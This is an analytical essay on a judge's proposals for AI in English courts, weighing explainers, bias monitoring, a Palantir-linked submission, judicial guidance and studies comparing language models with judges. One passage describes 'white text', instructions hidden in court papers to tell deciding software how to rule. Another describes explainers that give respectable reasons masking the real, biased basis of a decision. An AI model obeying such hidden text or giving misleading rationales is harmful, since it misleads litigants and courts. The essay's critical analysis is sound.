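Buckland wants AI decisions to be explainable, but he worries that lawyers would exploit the explanations. If a sentencing tool gave a lot of weight to remorse, lawyers would coach their clients to write long letters of apology, and a defendant who maintained his innocence would do worse than one who had learned what to write. He compares this to companies adjusting their websites to rank higher in Google's search results.

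His solution is "calibrated transparency". Judges and lawyers would receive a detailed explanation, while defendants and the public would receive a more general one. The courts would regularly change the weights in the software, look at a defendant's behaviour over a longer period, and train lawyers not to game the system. Judges would have to give their own reasons alongside the AI's recommendation.

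The last of these is sensible, and it would also discourage judges from simply following the machine. The rest has problems. Buckland adds that courts should publish every level of explanation, in keeping with open justice, so anyone planning to game the system could read the detailed one. He has also wavered over who should receive the detailed explanation. In an interview with Kate Ludlow, chief executive of the consultancy Saxton Bampfylde, he suggested that it might go to the participants in a case, which would include the defendant.

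Changing the weights is worse, because if remorse takes four months off a sentence in March and two in April, two people who did the same thing will serve different terms only because of when they were sentenced. English courts already deal with coaching, since the sentencing guidelines are public, defence lawyers prepare their clients with them in mind, and judges have to decide whether an apology is sincere. The courts accept some insincere apologies so that everyone can know the rules.

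### The bias protocol and the explainers

Buckland proposes a four-level protocol for finding and reducing bias. At the first level, "data scrutiny", a Data Ethics Board would examine the training data with help from historians and social scientists. For example, a model trained on American education cases from before 1954 would learn that racially separate schools were lawful, because the Supreme Court had not yet decided *Brown v. Board of Education*.

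The second level, "model transparency", relies on what Buckland calls Legal AI Explainers, separate programs that would turn another system's decision into a series of legal steps, each tied to a rule or precedent. He writes a sample explanation of the sentence for a man who has pleaded guilty to possessing five grams of cocaine with intent to supply. The guideline gives a starting point of 18 months in prison. The man has no previous convictions and has taken steps towards rehabilitation, which reduces the sentence to 15 months. He pleaded guilty at the first opportunity, which reduces it by a third to ten months, suspended for two years.

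The sums are right, but the explanation opens by recommending "a 24-month suspended sentence". That could refer to the two years of suspension, but most readers would take it as the length of the sentence, which is more than twice what the calculation supports. The slip is small and the example is made up, but a defendant who received this explanation would not know from the first line what sentence he faced. The sample also doesn't show how much of the three-month reduction came from the clean record and how much from rehabilitation, which is the only part of the calculation that requires judgement.

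A deeper difficulty is that an explainer could produce a good legal argument for a sentence that the main system had reached in some other way. If the system had added two months because of the man's postcode, the explainer might give a respectable reason for them, and the bias would be harder to find than if there had been no explanation. For some purposes this might not matter. A lawyer could still test the cocaine explanation against the guideline and find any mistake of law, and an appeal court also judges the reasons a judge gives without being able to check whether they were the real ones.

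Buckland also suggests adding small random variations to the explanations, to stop people working out the exact formula. This would make the explanations even less reliable, because they would be accurate on average but not necessarily in each case. He takes the idea from differential privacy, a technique that adds noise to statistics so that nobody can learn facts about an individual. That works for statistics because their users want to know about the group, but a defendant wants to know about his own case. If rehabilitation took one month off his sentence and the explanation puts it at two, his lawyer may drop a good ground of appeal. The suggestion therefore conflicts with Buckland's own fifth rule, which he justifies partly by the defendant's need to challenge decisions.

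At the third level, "continuous monitoring", a second AI system would monitor the first. If it detected that the recommended bail for people from one postcode had gradually risen over several weeks, it could test whether the recommendation changed when only the postcode did. This is a good use of AI, and far quicker than waiting for researchers to collect files. But Buckland would also let the system correct itself by changing how much weight it gives to different data. His sixth rule requires experts to approve significant changes beforehand. He asks for small adjustments and a log of each one, but many small changes can add up to a significant one that no expert has approved.

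An AI Justice Impact Unit would carry out the fourth level, "societal impact assessment". In Buckland's example, a city introduces software to help with bail decisions, and fewer people are in prison awaiting trial. The unit then finds that nearly all the improvement has gone to defendants from affluent areas, because the software favours people with steady jobs and fixed addresses. The unit could recommend support to help poorer defendants meet those conditions, as well as changes to the software.

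Buckland accepts that no system will be free of bias, and looks for a threshold for how much is acceptable. American employment regulators use a four-fifths rule, under which they may suspect discrimination if one group's success rate is below 80% of the highest group's. A bail tool that recommended release for 70% of one group and 57% of another would just pass. He thinks this test may be too weak for courts, and has the same doubt about the more flexible test in British equality law, but offers no replacement. His boards and units would therefore have no agreed point at which to switch a system off, though they would have many ways to measure its bias.

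Buckland proposes many such bodies, including the ethics boards, the impact unit, a joint board of judges, lawyers and technologists for England and Wales, the panel that approves changes, and the commission with access to the models. He writes that their number matters less than the principle of "do no harm". He also asks who would appoint the members of an ethics board and who would settle their disagreements, but leaves both questions open. These questions matter because the state is a party to every public prosecution and should not control the people who check the court's software.

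### The submission with Palantir

As an annex to the paper, Buckland included a submission to the Leveson Review, an independent review of the criminal courts led by the retired judge Sir Brian Leveson. He wrote the submission with William Rees, a former barrister who works for the data and AI company Palantir and contributed on its behalf. Buckland declares that he is neither employed by Palantir nor affiliated with it, and that he took part as an individual.

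The submission is more practical than the rest of the paper and deals more directly with the Crown Court backlog. An AI "compliance agent" would read the documents that lawyers upload to the court's digital case system and compare them with the rules and the judge's orders. If the prosecution missed a deadline for handing over evidence, the agent would send a reminder, then alert court staff if nothing happened. Other agents would draft routine orders and indictments, confirm that witnesses can attend, and flag unusual charging decisions. Another would estimate the likely sentence to help magistrates decide whether to keep a case or send it to the Crown Court.

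Buckland and Rees estimate that all this could be working within about 12 weeks, but they offer little evidence that a reader could check. They refer to successful projects in hospitals and government agencies, but say the details are too sensitive to publish and invite readers to contact them. The estimate seems to cover setting up and testing the software, and it is hard to see how the courts could also create the oversight that Buckland demands in that time. PROBabLE Futures' *Consultation Response to Sir Brian Leveson's Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* (2025), which a group of academics sent to the same review, warns against treating speed as the key measure. The academics feared that court staff might be unable to oversee the tools properly, and that inaccurate outputs could do serious damage later in a case.

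Palantir's interest is open, but it still affects how the technical advice should be read. Buckland and Rees name the company's own AI platform as an example of what the technology can do. They also treat as essential an "ontology", a digital model of the courts that links cases, people and documents. Palantir uses the same word for the core of its products. If a court based its requirements on this submission, Palantir would probably meet them well. Officials should consult a rival supplier, or someone with nothing to sell, before accepting the design or the timetable.

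The two authors propose supervision by a committee led by senior judges and a Chief AI Officer for the criminal courts, with real authority over which systems the courts buy. The officer would report to senior judges and to ministers. Buckland gives the example of North Macedonia, where court presidents steered sensitive cases to friendly judges. That is a reason to keep ministers well away from software that drafts charges or estimates sentences.

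Buckland and Rees also write that AI should make no decisions "that might impact the outcome of a matter whatsoever". Some of their own tools come close to breaking this rule. For example, an estimate of the likely sentence can affect whether a defendant goes before a jury, even if a magistrate makes the final choice. The rule conflicts more plainly with "AI, Judges and Judgement", in which the AI decides the outcome in Tiers 2 and 3. Buckland took both positions in the October lecture, saying that AI should remain advisory and that courts should not hesitate to introduce automated adjudication "at the earliest possible opportunity".

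In the body of the paper, Buckland is in favour of letting software convict speeding drivers, but in the annex he is against it. Limiting the ban to criminal courts and the automation to civil claims and parking would not reconcile the two, because Tier 2 includes minor traffic cases and speeding is a crime in England.

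## How the paper was received and how its claims have held up

No other author appears to have published a review of Buckland's paper or cited it. Most discussion of its ideas has come from Buckland himself, in talks and interviews.

One of those talks was with the law professor Nicholas Stephanopoulos at Harvard Law School on 20 November 2024. According to Harvard Law Today's *Justice is not justice if it is a desiccated calculating machine*, the two agreed that AI could streamline some legal work under careful human oversight, and that its effect on that month's US election needed more study. Stephanopoulos called the known examples of AI disinformation in the campaign "pretty paltry" and wanted much more proof before supporting special rules for AI. Buckland agreed, but added that perception is everything because many people now refuse to believe things that are plainly true, which is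 the liar's dividend applied to voters. Stephanopoulos's demand for proof also applies to the liar's dividend in court, since the paper's only example there is Doolin's failed attempt.

### What the courts and the ministry did

In December 2023, a month after the paper appeared, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary gave judges in England and Wales their first official advice on AI, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Judicial Guidance*. The guidance covers how judges can use AI tools safely, while Buckland asked which cases a machine might decide. Nothing suggests that he influenced it.

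The judiciary revised its advice twice in 2025. The current version, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), lists AI as potentially useful for summarising long texts, preparing presentations and handling email. The judiciary does not recommend AI for legal research, because it considers AI a poor way to find new information that a judge cannot check. It also advises against using AI for legal analysis, saying that public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning".

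The judiciary therefore sorts tasks largely by how easily a judge can check the result, while Buckland sorts cases by how much judgement they need. Under the guidance, a judge may use a secure tool to summarise the papers in a murder trial, but should not rely on it for the law on a parking fine. Under Buckland's tiers, software may decide the parking fine. In Tier 1, software also helps judges with research and analysis, the two tasks the judiciary advises against.

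An advantage of the judiciary's method is that nobody needs to know beforehand which cases are simple. However, judges must always read the underlying documents themselves, which protects a defendant whose letter might otherwise go unread but limits how much time a summary can save.

The guidance also covers "white text", typed in white on a white page so that a computer reads it but a person does not. Buckland had imagined a rich company building a copy of the court's algorithm to test its arguments, but white text costs nothing. A hidden instruction can at most distort a summary if a judge reads the papers, but if software decides a small claim under Tier 2, a party could use one to tell the software how to decide.

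The Ministry of Justice published its AI Action Plan in summer 2025. In his October lecture, Buckland summarised the plan as promising that AI would support human judgment, not replace it, and that testing would be rigorous where liberty was at stake. The ministry had also created a Justice AI Unit and was developing a chatbot to help people resolve disputes over arrangements for their children.

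In the interview with Kate Ludlow, Saxton Bampfylde's *Why AI must be our partner not our replacement*, Buckland said that the ministry's plan "accords with what I've been saying". The plan fits his principle that AI should assist judges, but it fits his two automated tiers less well. The agreement does not show that he influenced the plan, since few people in the field would object to the ministry's principles, and in the lecture he was still urging the new unit to take up his suggestions.

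The ministry has since moved closer to what he and Rees proposed for the Crown Court. In June, the Deputy Prime Minister, David Lammy, announced AI legal assistants for the court, as reported in Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week* (2026). The assistants are to analyse case material, do legal research and identify cases that are ready for trial, according to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court cases*. Identifying those cases resembles the work of their "compliance agent". The judiciary tells judges not to use AI for legal research, and it remains to be decided whether a purpose-built tool overcomes that objection.

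In its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* of 9 October 2026, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary undertook to adopt AI "to support but not replace judicial decision-making". AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion, as Scottish Legal News reported in *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI*. Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, issued the statement a month before he was due to become Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, quotes the statement's central safeguard, that the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work.

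Buckland remembers the first paper as stating this principle, which rules out Tiers 2 and 3 for work that belongs to judges. Buckland would have people review a random sample of the software's decisions, while Birss wants a judge to review all of them. Parliament could still take minor cases away from judges, as it did when it created automatic online convictions, so the statement does not settle who will deal with an uncontested fine.

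The judiciary has so far tested AI on lower-risk work such as transcription, redaction and chronologies. The pilots also examined how much human checking the results need, which largely determines whether such tools save time. If a judge needs ninety minutes to write a chronology and an hour to verify one that software produced in a minute, the software saves about a third of the judge's time. A steering group under the lead AI judge will assess new tools before the courts use them. This is better than having a Chief AI Officer who answers partly to ministers, as Buckland and Rees wanted.

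### What other judges and scholars would let a machine decide

A month before Buckland's paper, an international group of academics published *JudicialTech supporting justice*. According to Barnett and Ormerod's *JudicialTech friend or foe*, the group went through a case stage by stage, from advice and preparation to pretrial negotiation, digital courts and algorithms that give judgment. The summary that accompanies Barnett's *AI risks and rewards* (2023) says the group concluded that algorithms must not replace judges, which is firmer than anything in Buckland's paper. Working by stages also avoids one of Buckland's difficulties, the need to label a whole case "determinative" at the start, because the same case can contain some steps that suit a computer and others that do not.

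Lord Sumption, a retired Supreme Court justice, also thinks that AI should never replace human judges. But he sees a use for it in organising information and condensing long documents, especially in complicated cases, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. He therefore finds AI most useful in the kind of case where Buckland would restrict it most. The two men have different ways of saving time in mind. A tool could help a judge search the thousands of documents that a fraud trial may involve, but a parking fine involves only a page or two, so the only way to save much time on it is to remove the judge.

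*AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, which reports on focus groups with 12 UK judges, points to the same conclusion. It explores views from first-instance hearings to appeals, and its participants, five of whom were Supreme Court justices, saw some of a judge's functions as impossible to delegate. Twelve people are too few to represent the whole judiciary, and the work of Supreme Court justices is far removed from the routine cases that Buckland wants to automate. A magistrate who handles many speeding cases might disagree about which functions can be delegated.

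In *No judicial drones*, an article on the focus groups, Smith recalls the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's Hercules, an imaginary judge with superhuman intelligence and unlimited time, but concludes that the ideal judge is still human. Hercules makes a useful contrast, though, with Buckland's Solomon, whose advantage was knowing how a mother would feel. A computer can read everything and does not tire, so it might come to share Hercules's advantages over real judges.

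### Does AI suit rules better than discretion?

Buckland's central claim is that AI may manage decisions under settled rules but struggles where a judge needs more than those rules. In an experiment relevant to this claim, Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a task that 31 US federal judges had already done, a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The case had four versions, which differed in whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent.

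Someone who follows the law strictly should respond only to the second difference. GPT-4o did so, much like law students in the same experiment. The judges did the opposite and responded to sympathy. Posner and Saran then tried various instructions to make the model decide more like a judge, but none worked. The sample of judges is small, about eight per version if evenly divided, so the size of the sympathy effect is uncertain.

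The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports on an April 2026 lecture in which Posner described a further experiment. The participants had to work out which jurisdiction's law governed a dispute. Human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models made no mistakes. GPT did equally well whether it applied a fixed rule or a looser standard.

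These results support the first half of Buckland's claim more strongly than he might expect. In the Ludlow interview, he said that a language model's answers are not logical deduction, and he compared the model to a customer in a bar who orders whatever everybody else is drinking. But if a model applies legal rules more accurately than judges do, a litigant has little reason to care whether it uses logical deduction.

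The second half is harder to assess, because it is unclear whether the judges who responded to sympathy were judging well. Buckland counts the influence of a defendant's mugshot on a ruling as a human failing, but the influence of a judge's experience of life as humanity. The two are difficult to tell apart in the war crimes experiment. Posner suspects that strict legalism is a weakness and asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Norton and Rapoport (2025), in *I'll Be the Judge of That!*, also quote the argument from "Judge AI" that departing from rules may be a strength in human judges. However, the victims of a likeable war criminal might prefer the students' strict legalism.

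Later experiments identified the weakness more precisely as a failure to balance law and justice. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, across six sets of short scenarios and about 50,000 decisions. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, and when told to do justice, they disregarded the law, whereas the human participants balanced the two. The models became only somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy for a litigant or to predict what a judge would do.

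So these models could respond to fairness, but they did not weigh it against a rule, as a court often must. That would matter in Buckland's lower tiers. Mr Johnson, who drove drunk to get his wife to hospital, might do reasonably well before such a machine, because the law it would follow allows for "special reasons". The pensioner with Alzheimer's who owed £3.34 would probably do badly, because the law was against her and she needed somebody to decide that the case was not worth pursuing.

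The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may balance law and fairness better. The experiments also used written cases, so they did not test the skill Buckland values most, deciding whether to believe a witness.

### Sentencing, and the choice of model

At Harvard Law School, Buckland called sentencing "quite a formulaic exercise" and suggested that software could give busy judges analysis and recommendations. The best evidence for this is *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), which compared sentences proposed by language models with those of human judges. Nobody knows the correct sentence in such a test, so the researchers used the judges' average as a benchmark. Every model came closer to it than the judges did, and the researchers concluded that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges.

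That conclusion depends heavily on using the judges' average sentence as the benchmark. Suppose five judges would give the same burglar 10, 14, 18, 22 and 26 months. The average is 18 months, and a program that proposed 20 would be nearer to it than four of the five judges. But the judge who chose 26 may have been the only one to notice that the burglar knew the victim was ill. An average also reflects any prejudice that most of the judges share. The result is good evidence that software could warn a judge whose sentence is far out of line, but weaker evidence for letting software choose the sentence.

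A court's choice of model also matters. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment that collected 158,388 pieces of advice from five AI systems on whether to break a contract. Suppose a workshop has promised a lathe to one buyer for £10,000, and a second buyer offers £15,000. If the first buyer would lose £2,000 from the breach, the workshop could compensate him in full and still gain £3,000. When a non-lawyer asked questions of this kind, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time.

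That gap is wider than the one between Buckland's two asylum judges. The comparison is imperfect because the models were giving business advice, not ruling on what the law required. Still, Buckland expects courts to adapt commercial models and AI to provide standardised outcomes. If models differ this much on legal questions too, outcomes will stay standardised only while a court keeps the same supplier.

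Posner doubts that AI will replace judges soon. One of his reasons is that the grounds a model gives may not be what produced its decision, which is also a problem for Buckland's Legal AI Explainers. Another is that models learn from published judgments, which contain the official justification for a decision and may leave out what influenced the judge. This could explain why the models in Posner's experiments were so strict.

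He thinks judges are more likely to come to rely on AI without always saying so. Surveys suggest that most US federal judges already use it in some way. One appeal judge openly described asking a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. In England, the judiciary does not generally require judges to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment, so a litigant may never learn that software summarised her evidence. This makes undue deference to AI hard to detect.

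### Delay and public trust

The 2023 paper presents AI as a solution to delay. By September 2026 Buckland was warning that it also creates work for the courts. *UK judges urged to apply costs regime to limit AI slop litigation* (So, 2026) reports a speech in which he described people without lawyers using AI to turn a grievance into a formal claim, witness statements and a list of authorities. The cost of a lawyer's time used to limit the length of such documents. AI has removed that limit, but the other side and the court still have to read the documents.

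Buckland wants judges to use their existing power to make people pay the costs they cause through unreasonable conduct. Courts would warn litigants at the start that they are responsible for checking whatever AI writes for them. He would be lenient with someone who honestly believed a false citation, and stricter with someone who kept relying on it after learning that the case did not exist. The distinction is fair, but the threat of having to pay will have little effect on people with no money, and he acknowledges that many people represent themselves because they cannot afford a lawyer.

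Buckland's view of public trust has also shifted. In 2023 he worried that people who distrusted automated courts would appeal to human judges in large numbers. In the October 2025 lecture he asked whether familiarity with AI would make people readily consent to automated decisions, and answered "a resounding yes". His evidence was that millions of people accept automated rulings on PayPal purchases. But a buyer who loses a £20 dispute loses only the money and does not get a criminal record, and may have accepted the process because it was quick, without thinking it fair.

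Buckland's prediction that people will take private disputes to automated services is better supported. Posner points to AI arbitration platforms, including one from the American Arbitration Association, whose providers promise much cheaper decisions. He thinks AI could become common in arbitration before it does in the courts.

Buckland told Ludlow that a ride in a driverless car had terrified him for a few minutes and then felt fine. But he also said that one or two bad cases in court could set AI back. If he is right, the order in which courts automate their work matters a lot, because an early scandal over parking fines could also keep useful tools out of the Crown Court.

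Posner gives a reason for keeping human judges that does not depend on their being more accurate than machines. In a case so close that it could go either way, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." Better models could weaken Buckland's argument, which relies on machines being bad at reflective judgement, but they would not weaken Posner's.
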